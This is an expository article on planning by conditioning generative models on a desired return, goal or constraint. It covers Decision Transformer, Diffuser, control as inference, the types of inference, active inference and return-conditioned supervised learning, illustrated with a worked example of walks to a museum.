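# Planning by conditioning a generative model on a desired outcome or value

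## What does it mean to plan by conditioning a generative model?

Planning by conditioning uses a generative model to decide what to do. The model has learned from example sequences of events and can produce new ones like them. The user specifies how a sequence should turn out, for instance that a robot ends up at its charging dock, and the model fills in the steps leading there, which serve as the plan.

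The method was developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained the kind of neural network that underlies language models to predict actions from a desired total reward. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a model that uses the technique behind image generators to draft all the steps of a plan together. The 2021 approach now has its own chapter in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge draws on both neuroscience and machine learning to ask whether people also plan this way, and he thinks that deliberate human planning mostly does work like this.

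### Terms

A state is the situation at one moment, such as which junction a visitor has reached while walking through a small town. An action is what the visitor does next, such as turning left. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, whether recorded or generated by a model.

A reward is a number attached to each step. If the visitor wants to reach the museum quickly, the reward could be −1 for every block walked before arriving. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, so a walk that reaches the museum after seven blocks has a return of −7. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as $R(\tau) = \sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The museum example leaves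 out the discount because a short walk doesn't need it.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A world model predicts what follows from an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, writes the behaviour of an environment as $p(x' \mid x, u)$, the probability of landing in state $x'$ after taking action $u$ in state $x$, and describes a model as the part of a system that is meant to mimic this behaviour. The model is optional, since a system can learn a good policy by trial and error alone. A rollout is the sequence of states a world model predicts when it is run forward from the present state, one action after another.

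A generative model has learned a probability distribution over some kind of data and can sample from it. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes such a model as approximating an unknown distribution as closely as possible while ensuring that sampling takes little computation. The data can be pictures or sentences, but for planning they are usually trajectories. The recorded trajectories that the model learned from are called its behaviour data.

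A world model in the narrow sense covers only the dynamics, which in the case of walks through a city means where you get to if you turn left. A generative model of trajectories also covers the habits of the people who walked there, including how often they turned left. Janner and colleagues wanted to model these habits too, because they considered the distribution of actions just as important for planning as the dynamics. The literature does not always make this distinction. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) applies "world model" to internal simulations or representations of environments generally, and the survey *World Models* (2026) discusses Diffuser under that heading.

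The last term is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. To calculate it from a set of records, we keep only the records in which the second thing is true and find the fraction of those in which the first is also true.

### Two routes to a plan

Planning by conditioning means sampling a trajectory from a trained generative model, given the present state and a target. The target is a property that the trajectory is assumed to have. In the version that *Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making* (2023) follows, the model samples a sequence of future states, and a second, smaller model infers which action leads from the present state to the first of them. The system takes that action, observes the resulting state, and samples again. It doesn't need to score and compare rival plans, because the target has already shaped the sample.

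Search over rollouts, by contrast, applies the goal by scoring candidate plans after proposing them. The planner proposes several sequences of actions, runs each one through a world model, adds up the rewards, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. The simplest version, random shooting, proposes sequences at random. Better versions use the scores from one round to choose the proposals for the next, or grow a tree of possibilities and explore mostly the promising branches.

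Working systems often combine the two approaches. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (March 2026) describes diffusion planners, the family that includes Diffuser, as sampling candidate futures and then selecting among them. In *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), a generative model generates the first candidates, then a search rolls their actions forward through several learned world models and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) uses the generative model only for short local jumps and plans the long route by search.

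### A walk to the museum

Suppose we have records of 100 walks that all start from the same junction. Sixty walkers turned left, and 6 of them reached the museum. The other 40 turned right, and 20 of them reached it. The town is deterministic: the same turn at the same junction always leads to the same street. The walks therefore differ only because the walkers made different choices.

A generative model that has learned these records perfectly will, with no target, turn left with probability 0.60 and right with probability 0.40. This is its prior over plans, or the first step of it. Now condition on "reaches the museum". Of the 100 walks 26 survive, and 20 of them turned right, so the probability of turning right rises from 0.40 to 20/26, about 0.77. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without discarding anything:

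$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{museum}) = \frac{P(\text{right}) \times P(\text{museum} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{museum})} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.50}{0.26} \approx 0.77$$

Conditioning reweights the options. It multiplies each option's old probability by how often that option led to the museum, divided by how often walks in general did. For turning right, this factor is 0.50/0.26, a little under 2. For turning left, it is 0.10/0.26, a little under 0.4, which lowers the probability of turning left from 0.60 to 0.23.

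The 0.50 reflects what people did after turning right, and half of them walked past the museum. It is not a property of the right-hand street, which either connects to the museum or doesn't.

One good turn does not guarantee arrival, so the model has to condition again at the next junction. Suppose that of the 40 people who turned right, 15 climbed a hill and all arrived, while 25 went straight on. Of those 25, 5 took a lane that ends at the museum and 20 missed it. Without a target, the model samples the hill with probability 15/40, or 0.375. Conditioning on arrival raises this to 15/20, or 0.75. If the model samples going straight on instead, conditioning at the next junction raises the lane's probability from 0.20 to 1, because only the people who took the lane arrived. Of the people who turned left, 6 crossed a bridge and arrived, while the 54 who did not cross never arrived, so the probability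 of crossing given arrival is also 1.

| Route | Blocks walked | Probability with no target | Probability given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up the hill | 7 | 0.15 | 15/26 ≈ 0.58 |
| Right, straight on, then the lane | 5 | 0.05 | 5/26 ≈ 0.19 |
| Left, then over the bridge | 9 | 0.06 | 6/26 ≈ 0.23 |
| Any walk that misses the museum | – | 0.74 | 0 |

Whichever way the draws fall, the walker gets there. This is no accident of the numbers. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, set out the general result, which goes back to the mathematician Joseph Doob. Let $V(x)$ be the probability of reaching the target from state $x$ if the process just runs on as usual. Then replace each ordinary step probability $p(x, y)$, for going from $x$ to $y$, with

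$$\tilde p(x, y) = p(x, y)\,\frac{V(y)}{V(x)}$$

At the first junction $V$ is 0.26 and on the right-hand street it is 0.50, so the formula gives 0.77, as before. (In general $V$ also depends on how much time is left, but we can ignore that in the town example.) A process that follows the new probabilities always meets the condition, because any step after which the target can't be reached now has probability zero. It also departs from the original process as little as the condition allows. In the table, for example, the hill is three times as common as the lane both before and after conditioning.

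The values of $V$ can be calculated by working backwards from the museum, where $V$ is 1. At any earlier point, $V$ is the average of the values one step ahead, each weighted by how likely that step is. For the first junction, that gives 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.26. The alternative is to generate whole walks and keep the successes, which Coghi and Garrahan call highly inefficient and in many cases impossible. This would take about four walks per success in the museum example, but a million if only one walk in a million arrived. A trained neural network instead learns an approximation to the conditioned probabilities from data, so it only roughly preserves the guarantee of arrival that the exact calculation gives.

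Someone with a map would instead count the blocks on each route from the junction to the museum, find nine over the bridge, seven over the hill and five by the lane, and take the lane. They don't need records of earlier walkers, and it doesn't matter to them that hardly anyone goes that way. The conditioned model takes the lane less than one time in five. This isn't a mistake, because it was conditioned only on arrival, and all three routes reach the museum. To get the short route, we have to condition on a short route as well.

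### Four kinds of target

Janner and colleagues put the general recipe in one line:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability the model assigns to a trajectory before any target is given, and $h(\tau)$ is a weight that expresses the target. The sign $\propto$ means the products still need rescaling to sum to 1. In the museum example, $h$ is 1 for walks that arrive and 0 for the rest. Because the two factors are separate, we can use one trained model for many targets by changing only $h$.

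The first kind of target is a return. If we ask the town model for a walk with a return of −5, only the lane remains. Chen and colleagues tried almost exactly this to find short paths on a random graph of 20 points. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. Conditioning on a return requires choosing one, and they did not want to give the model the length of the best path. Instead, they let it predict its own returns and multiplied the predicted probability of a path of $k$ steps by a factor proportional to $(11 - k)^{10}$, which favours three steps over six by about 110 to 1. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible, although the training data included no expert walks. This is a toy problem, and they did not use this weighting elsewhere in the paper, but it is the museum example carried out with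 a trained model. A return can also act as a graded weight, so that every trajectory is allowed but better ones are favoured. Janner and colleagues do this by treating reward as evidence that a step was the right one.

An end state, such as the museum, is simpler to specify. Janner and colleagues compare planning toward one to restoring a picture with a hole in it. The first and last states are the surviving pixels, and the model fills in the states between them to fit both. The next step then depends on the future as well as the past, as is normal when making a decision, though unusual when making a prediction.

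A constraint restricts the route. Suppose the visitor is afraid of bridges. Conditioning on "arrives without crossing the bridge" leaves 20 of the 26 successful walks, and the probabilities of the hill and the lane become 0.75 and 0.25. Strictly speaking, an end state is a constraint too, and Ajay and colleagues list reaching a goal alongside visiting states in a certain order and avoiding certain areas. They also show that constraints can be combined. They trained a model on trajectories of a simulated robot moving around two circles, one inside the other. Some trajectories were labeled "ends inside the large circle" and others "ends outside the small one". Given both labels, the model produced trajectories that ended in the ring between the circles.

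The fourth kind is a goal or value stated in words, such as "take the scenic route" or "be considerate to the people who live here". A list of turns doesn't show which of the 100 walks were scenic, so the model must also have learned from something that connects words with walks, perhaps descriptions that the walkers wrote. The weight $h$ then depends on what the model has learned about how people use those words. Anyone could check a finished walk for its return, its destination or whether it crossed a forbidden bridge, but people may judge differently whether it was considerate. Millidge's essay is mainly about such targets, and its central example is a person who asks for a plan that fits the description "what I should do".

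## Is choosing a plan the same as drawing an inference?

Conditioning on "reaches the museum" is ordinary inference, because a walk either reaches the museum or doesn't. A return is harder to condition on because it is a number, and we may not know in advance which number to choose. Researchers therefore define an event, "this trajectory was optimal", whose probability rises with the return. Choosing a plan then means inferring what we probably did, given that the trajectory was optimal. In a deterministic environment, the result is close to what an ordinary planner would choose, and we can say exactly how the two differ. The match is worse when outcomes depend on chance or the planner lacks relevant knowledge.

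### Reward as evidence

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ to each step of a trajectory. It equals 1 if the step was optimal, and its probability depends on the reward $r_t$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r_t)$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have a maximum, we can meet this condition by subtracting it from every reward. With a maximum of 3, for example, a reward of 3 becomes 0 and a reward of 1 becomes −2. For trajectories with the same number of steps, this multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the trajectories' relative probabilities don't change.

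Now let $O$ be the event that every step was optimal. Given a trajectory $\tau$, its probability is the product of the probabilities for the separate steps. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the rewards add up to the return $R(\tau)$:

$$P(O \mid \tau) = \exp(r_1) \times \exp(r_2) \times \dots = \exp(R(\tau))$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\tau \mid O) = \frac{P(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))}{P(O)} \propto P(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))$$

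This is the general recipe $p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$ again, with $\exp(R(\tau))$ as the weight $h$, and Diffuser uses it in this form.

Suppose a visitor can take three walks, and the return measures how much they would enjoy each one. People take the high street with probability 0.7, the park with probability 0.2 and the river path with probability 0.1. The returns are 0, 1 and 3, and the shift subtracts 3 from each to give −3, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 0.05, 0.14 and 1. Multiplying these by the priors gives about 0.035, 0.027 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 0.162, gives probabilities of about 0.22 for the high street, 0.17 for the park and 0.62 for the river path.

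The river path was the least common walk and is now the most probable. The high street is still more probable than the park, although the visitor would enjoy the park more. The high street started out 3.5 times as probable as the park, and the park's one extra unit of return offsets only a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

To change the balance, we can divide every reward by a number $\alpha$, the temperature, before taking the exponential:

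| Walk | Return | No target | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Park | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| River path | 3 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the walk with the highest return. A walk with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero at any temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the units of reward affect the probabilities, whereas an ordinary planner picks the river path whether the returns are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 10 and 30.

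### A compromise between return and habit

The conditioned distribution also solves an optimisation problem. To state it, we need a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

In words, we draw trajectories from $q$, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under $q$ than under $p$, and average. The result is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $q$ includes a trajectory that $p$ rules out.

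Suppose we can choose any distribution $q$ over walks, and we score it by its expected return minus its divergence from the prior $p$:

$$J(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau) R(\tau) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $p(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))$ over all trajectories, which is the number we divide by to make the conditioned probabilities sum to 1. Then $\log p(\tau) + R(\tau)$ equals $\log Z + \log P(\tau \mid O)$. Substituting this into the score gives

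$$J(q) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid O))$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence can't go below zero, so the best choice of $q$ is the conditioned distribution.

With the original returns of 0, 1 and 3, copying other people's habits incurs no penalty, so it scores its average return of 0.5. Always taking the river path scores 3 − log 10, or about 0.70. The conditioned distribution has an expected return of 2.02 and a divergence of 0.84, so it scores 1.18. Adding a temperature $\alpha$ multiplies the divergence by $\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes departures from habit more heavily.

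Levine's derivation starts from a uniform prior over actions, so no action is more habitual than another. The penalty then becomes, apart from a constant, a bonus for entropy, $-\sum q \log q$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Maximising reward plus entropy is the basis of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods. Levine also notes that any other prior over actions can be included in the reward instead. Habit therefore works like an unstated reward in a model trained on people's walks. The river path's own reward must exceed the high street's by more than log 7, about 1.95, for the river path to become more probable.

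The calculation also resembles ordinary planning. Levine works backwards from the last step, as we did from the museum, finding for each state the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal. In a deterministic environment, the logarithm of this probability follows almost the same rule as the values in dynamic programming, the standard method for computing the best return available from each state. In both, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. But dynamic programming values a state by its best action, while inference uses a "soft" maximum that gives the other actions some weight. For the three walks, this soft maximum is $\log Z$, or 1.18, which lies between the average return of 0.5 and the best return of 3.

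In a deterministic environment, inference and planning differ by a known penalty, and lowering the temperature removes it. This result doesn't hold in a stochastic environment, because the best $q$ may make lucky outcomes more likely than any choice of actions could.

### How the idea developed

The earliest of these methods conditioned on a goal. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities, and calculated which actions were probable given that the goal was reached within a set number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) pointed out that this method requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions does not necessarily have the highest expected return.

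Their own method has no exponential. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each one as the probability of a yes-or-no event. They then imagine that the process stops at a random time $T$, with probability $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)$, and that the event can happen only at that final step. For a policy $\pi$, this gives

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \pi) = (1-\gamma) \times \text{expected discounted return of } \pi$$

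The policy that makes reward most probable is therefore exactly the one with the highest expected return, even when actions have uncertain results.

Toussaint and Storkey find it by alternately inferring which actions probably led to reward under the current policy and changing the policy to favour those actions. In the basic version, the conditioned action probabilities become the next round's policy. One round only shifts the policy towards better actions, so the steps must be repeated. They tested a faster version on a maze of 100 by 100 squares with unreliable moves, where it needed less computation than two standard planning methods. They warned against reading too much into this result, because their algorithm could use its knowledge of the starting square to skip irrelevant parts of the maze.

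Botvinick and Toussaint brought the idea to cognitive science in *Planning as inference* (2012). They suggested that a person might plan by first assuming that their actions will bring reward, then working out which actions make that assumption most plausible, instead of searching a tree of possible futures.

### Which kind of inference?

By 2024, "planning as inference" referred to several different calculations. That year, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues put them in a common form in *What type of inference is planning?* and showed that planning is a distinct type of inference.

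Suppose the bridge on the way to the museum sometimes opens for ships. Marginal inference adds up the probabilities of all trajectories and produces the whole conditioned distribution, from which planning by conditioning draws samples. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable trajectory, which includes a guess about whether the bridge is up or down. Marginal MAP inference finds the best fixed list of actions, averaging over both possibilities. A planner can do better than any fixed list by crossing if the bridge is down and taking another route if it is up.

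In the scheme of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, each calculation looks for the distribution $q$ over trajectories that maximises

$$F(q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[-E(q) + H(q)\right]$$

The energy term $E$ is the same for all of them. It is low when $q$ favours trajectories that have high returns and that the environment makes probable. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly returns count in it. Only the entropy term $H$ changes:

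| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A distribution over all trajectories | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t)$ |
| Planning | The best policy | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions | $H(s_1) + \sum_t \left[H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) - H(a_t)\right]$ |
| MAP | The most probable trajectory | 0 |

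The expression $H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the average uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action. The planning entropy includes this uncertainty because it comes from the environment, and no policy can remove it. The planning entropy does not include variety in the actions, but marginal inference does, which is why the conditioned distribution still assigns the high street a probability of 22%.

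The parameter $\lambda$ controls the planner's attitude to risk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that the planning objective equals the expected return under $q$, minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the probabilities of state changes under $q$ and the true probabilities. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the true probabilities is so large that the result is ordinary planning for the highest expected return. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this penalty, so $q$ can be more optimistic about which state changes will happen.

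Suppose one walk is certain to bring a return of 1, while another brings 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, for an average of 0.9. With $\lambda$ near zero, the certain walk scores higher. With $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to conditioning on optimality as Levine defines it, the risky walk scores $\log(\tfrac{1}{2}e^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{1.8})$, or about 1.26, which is more than the certain walk's score of 1. Conditioning raises the probability assigned to the risky walk's good outcome from 0.5 to 0.86.

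Levine recognized this problem and proposed a correction that keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. In the scheme of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, this corresponds to ordinary expected return plus an entropy bonus. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the problem by inferring whole policies instead of trajectories. Each policy gets a weight of $\exp(\text{expected return})$, so returns are averaged over luck before the exponential is applied. With equal priors on the two walks, the risky one gets a probability of 0.48, whereas averaging the exponentials gives it 0.56.

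If the environment is deterministic and the starting state is known, MAP inference, marginal MAP inference and planning all give the same optimal value. Marginal inference also leads to optimal choices in such an environment when the target is all-or-nothing, such as reaching the museum. When outcomes are random, marginal MAP inference has the weakness that its list of actions can't respond to events. MAP inference has the same weakness and also assumes a single course of events.

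Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues checked this on 5,000 small artificial problems with varying amounts of randomness. They used value belief propagation, an approximate form of planning inference that can handle problems with too many states to list. In highly random problems, it beat every other type of inference, including exact versions. When there was little randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the type of inference hardly mattered and they had no approximation error. In another problem, the planner could give up some reward so that it had to react less to the environment. A method based on marginal MAP made this trade and earned a reward of 0.33, while value belief propagation earned 1.

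The evidence from standard benchmarks is weaker. Value belief propagation performed about as well as the best older methods in four of six domains from a 2011 planning competition, but those four had very little randomness. It clearly outperformed the marginal MAP method in the other two, though even these were less random than the artificial problems in which it beat every other method. The older types of inference are therefore good substitutes for planning only when chance plays a small part.

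The comparison also assumes that the planner is given the environment's probabilities and rewards and has no prior favouring familiar actions. A generative model trained on recorded trajectories has to learn those probabilities, and choosing the right entropy term would not correct its errors in them or its bias towards common routes.

### When the planner has something to find out

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the "probability of being optimal" in these methods is misnamed, because it depends on expected reward and does not account for how much the planner still has to learn.

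Their example has many actions and one unknown. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 or −2, the same every time, but the planner doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. With ten rounds to play and even odds on action 2, trying it once and then sticking with the better action yields a total of 13.5 on average, while always taking action 1 yields 10. But action 2's expected reward on any single round is 0, so with 100 actions and a temperature of 1, weighting each action by the exponential of its expected reward gives action 2 a probability of only about 1 in 270. Adding more mediocre actions lowers that probability further, although they don't affect whether action 2 is worth trying. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, would try action 2 half the time.

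Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, deals with this by making information valuable in itself. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with the approach Levine describes. (Millidge also wrote the 2023 essay on human planning.) Levine's approach keeps a neutral model of the world and adds optimality as a separate variable. Active inference puts the preferences into the model as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. An agent that prefers to be warm expects to be warm, and acts to make itself warm. According to Millidge and colleagues, encoding goals this way adds a term to the objective, the expected gain in information about the state of the world. Levine's approach lacks this term and explores only by acting at random.

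Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, fit the theory into the scheme of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. They minimise a cost, so the signs are reversed. Starting from marginal inference, they first add the entropy of the actions, $H(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$, at each step. This cancels the credit for varied actions and turns marginal inference into planning. They then add

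$$2H(o_t \mid s_t, \theta) - H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t) - H(o_t \mid s_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $\theta$ stands for unknown facts, such as the layout of a maze. The terms with $o_t$ have two effects. They penalise states where observations are ambiguous, and they favour observations that would reveal something about $\theta$. The middle term favours keeping a range of next states open. Active inference, on this account, needs both the planning correction and the corrections for information.

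Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections on three small grid worlds, running each method 1,000 times. In one, a robot could check whether rocks were good or bad, collect them for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. The method with all the corrections collected 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average. Every other method went straight to the exit. In another, where the agent had to find gold without meeting a pit or a monster, plain marginal inference succeeded 1.2% of the time. The planning correction raised this to 5.5%, and all the corrections together raised it to 40.7%.

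They designed these tasks so that success would depend on gathering information, and they compared only inference methods of the same family. A planner that maximised expected reward and accounted for what it would learn from each check could also choose to check, without a separate term for information. O'Donoghue and colleagues regard this as the correct way to treat the problem, but the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so all but the simplest problems require some approximation. We can't tell from the grid worlds whether a bonus for information is a better approximation than Thompson sampling.

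## How does a model choose actions when told what return or goal to reach?

Planning as inference needs the environment's probabilities and rewards. If we have only recorded trajectories, we can instead label each step with what happened afterwards, train a model to predict the action from the state and the label, and then supply the label we want. This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. It can work very well when the data contain good examples of the desired result and chance has little effect on the outcome, but it does not clearly outperform methods that estimate how good each action is.

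### Labels from hindsight

If a visitor sets out for the museum but gets lost and ends up at the harbour, the walk is still a good example of how to reach the harbour. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) build their training data this way in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. They take the state and action at step $t$ and record the state $h$ steps later in the same trajectory as the goal. Any earlier point can be paired with any later one, so a trajectory with 20 points gives 190 examples.

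A return can also serve as the label. Each step then gets the total reward collected from that step to the end, known as the return-to-go. With either label, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega_t)$$

where $\omega_t$ is the label at step $t$. In words, the policy should give a high probability to the action that the record shows, given the state and what followed. Bad trajectories are useful too. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, point out that actions with mediocre results are correct examples for a policy that aims at mediocre results.

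### What the label does to the policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what this training would produce with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, meaning the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ in the recorded data. Given a target return $g$, the trained policy is

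$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with a return in place of "reaches the museum".

At the first junction in the town, 40 of the 100 walkers turned right. Suppose everyone who missed the museum gave up after 12 blocks, for a return of −12.

| Target return | $P(\text{target})$ | $P(\text{target} \mid \text{right})$ | Probability of turning right, given the target |
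|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.40 × 0.125 / 0.05 = 1 |
| −7 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.40 × 0.375 / 0.15 = 1 |
| −9 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| −12 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.74 ≈ 0.27 |

The policy matches the target return even when a higher return is possible. A target of −9 sends the visitor left towards the bridge, although both shorter routes start on the right. A target of −12 produces a walk that misses the museum. With a target of −6, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because nobody took a six-block walk.

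Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) start from the same kind of table in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They note that looking up every request in the records is slow and that an exact match often won't exist. A neural network can fill the gaps if the data have regular structure. For example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times at different strengths should be able to infer that a higher speed needs a harder hit. Without such structure, the network will still give an answer, but it may be useless.

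Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal return-conditioned policy is optimal in a deterministic environment if the target is the best achievable return and the data contain it. This guarantee does not hold in stochastic environments, and learning to reach a very rare target can take an impractical amount of data.

### Decision Transformer step by step

Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) applies this method with a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as the pieces of words in a language model. Each step of a trajectory becomes three tokens, in the order return-to-go, state, action. Because the return-to-go comes first, the model can use it when predicting the action. A small learned layer converts each token into a vector of a fixed size, and the model adds another vector that marks the time step. The model receives only the most recent steps, 20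 of them in the simulated walking tasks and 30 or 50 in Atari games.

During training, the model predicts each action from the tokens up to and including the current state. For discrete actions, such as pressing one of a few buttons, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but found no improvement.

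To use the model, we have to choose an initial target return. For the walking tasks, Chen and colleagues mostly used an expert's return. For one simulated robot, half the expert's return worked better because the robot's data contained relatively low returns. In the Atari games, they used either the highest return in the data or about five times that.

After each action, the system updates the target by subtracting the reward it just received. Suppose the second junction in the town is one block along the right-hand street. A visitor with a target of −5 turns right, walks one block and receives a reward of −1, which leaves a target of −5 − (−1) = −4. From here, the lane takes four more blocks and the hill takes six, so the visitor takes the lane to match the target of −4. If the target had stayed at −5, it would have matched neither route.

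The model produces one action at a time without predicting future states. After each action, the environment supplies the next state and the process repeats. If the model plans at all, it does so only through the target's effect on each action. Trajectory Transformer, a model from the same year, also predicts states and rewards, and searches among its predictions.

The model's choice of action also depends on the recent history. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only the current step, its score in the Atari game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the score of random play and 100 is that of a professional player. They suggest that the history helps the model identify which of the many players in the data produced the play it is continuing.

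### Asking for more or less

If the method works as intended, a higher target should produce a higher return. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between target and return in every task they tested, and in a few tasks the return matched the target almost exactly. In the Atari game Seaquest, targets above the highest return in the data sometimes produced returns that also exceeded it. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 in a game about landing a spacecraft.

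In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found a case where conditioning on a target return failed. Their data for a simulated two-legged walker came from one mediocre policy and one expert. A target of 100 gave a return of about 70, while a target of 110 gave about 105. Whatever the target, the model could only reproduce one policy or the other. Srivastava and colleagues' agent, by contrast, had achieved a range of returns as it learned, which may be why its return changed more gradually with the target.

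This means someone has to tune the target. Emmons and colleagues tuned it separately for each task, using values from 40 to 110. Tuning by trial requires running the policy in the environment, which learning from records alone is partly meant to avoid. Emmons and colleagues left open the problem of how to choose a target without such trials.

### The first versions

Three groups published versions of the method in late 2019. In every version, the agent collected its own data, so one round of training could produce better examples for the next.

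Srivastava and colleagues called their method Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning because the model takes the return as an input instead of predicting it. Each command gives the model a desired return and a number of steps in which to obtain it. The model trains on the best episodes so far, and the method then sets the next desired returns between the average return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The method beat both of its established competitors in a game based on Doom, but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than they did. It kept much of its performance when the whole reward arrived at the end of an episode, while the competing methods became unstable, slowed down or failed.

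Kumar and colleagues derived a similar method from the compromise between return and habit. They split the problem in two. The model copies the trajectories that go with each return $Z$, and a separate rule chooses which returns to ask for:

$$p_{\text{new}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(Z)\exp(Z/\alpha)$$

This applies the earlier exponential weighting, with temperature $\alpha$, to returns instead of whole trajectories. They got better results by labelling each action with its advantage, which is how much better the result was than usual from that state. They still reported a significant gap between their method and the best reinforcement learning of the time.

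Ghosh and colleagues used goals instead of returns. They proved that in a deterministic environment, if the data-collecting policy tries every action, the policy that best fits the hindsight labels is also the most likely to reach its goal. Reaching the goal here means being there when time runs out, so arriving sooner earns no extra reward. They reported better results than value-based and policy-gradient methods on several simulated robotics tasks.

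In the first two projects, the network could ignore its target. Both groups got better results by having the target multiply signals inside the network instead of just supplying it as an input alongside the state. Emmons and colleagues later found that supplying it as an input was enough if the network was large and carefully tuned. Their network, which had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, matched Decision Transformer on many tasks. They called the whole family of methods RvS, for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

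The paper also compared conditioning on a goal with conditioning on a return. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze and received a reward only on arrival. Goal conditioning scored 53.5 on average, and return conditioning scored 25.6. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to complete several chores, goal conditioning scored 54.0 and return conditioning scored 1.0.

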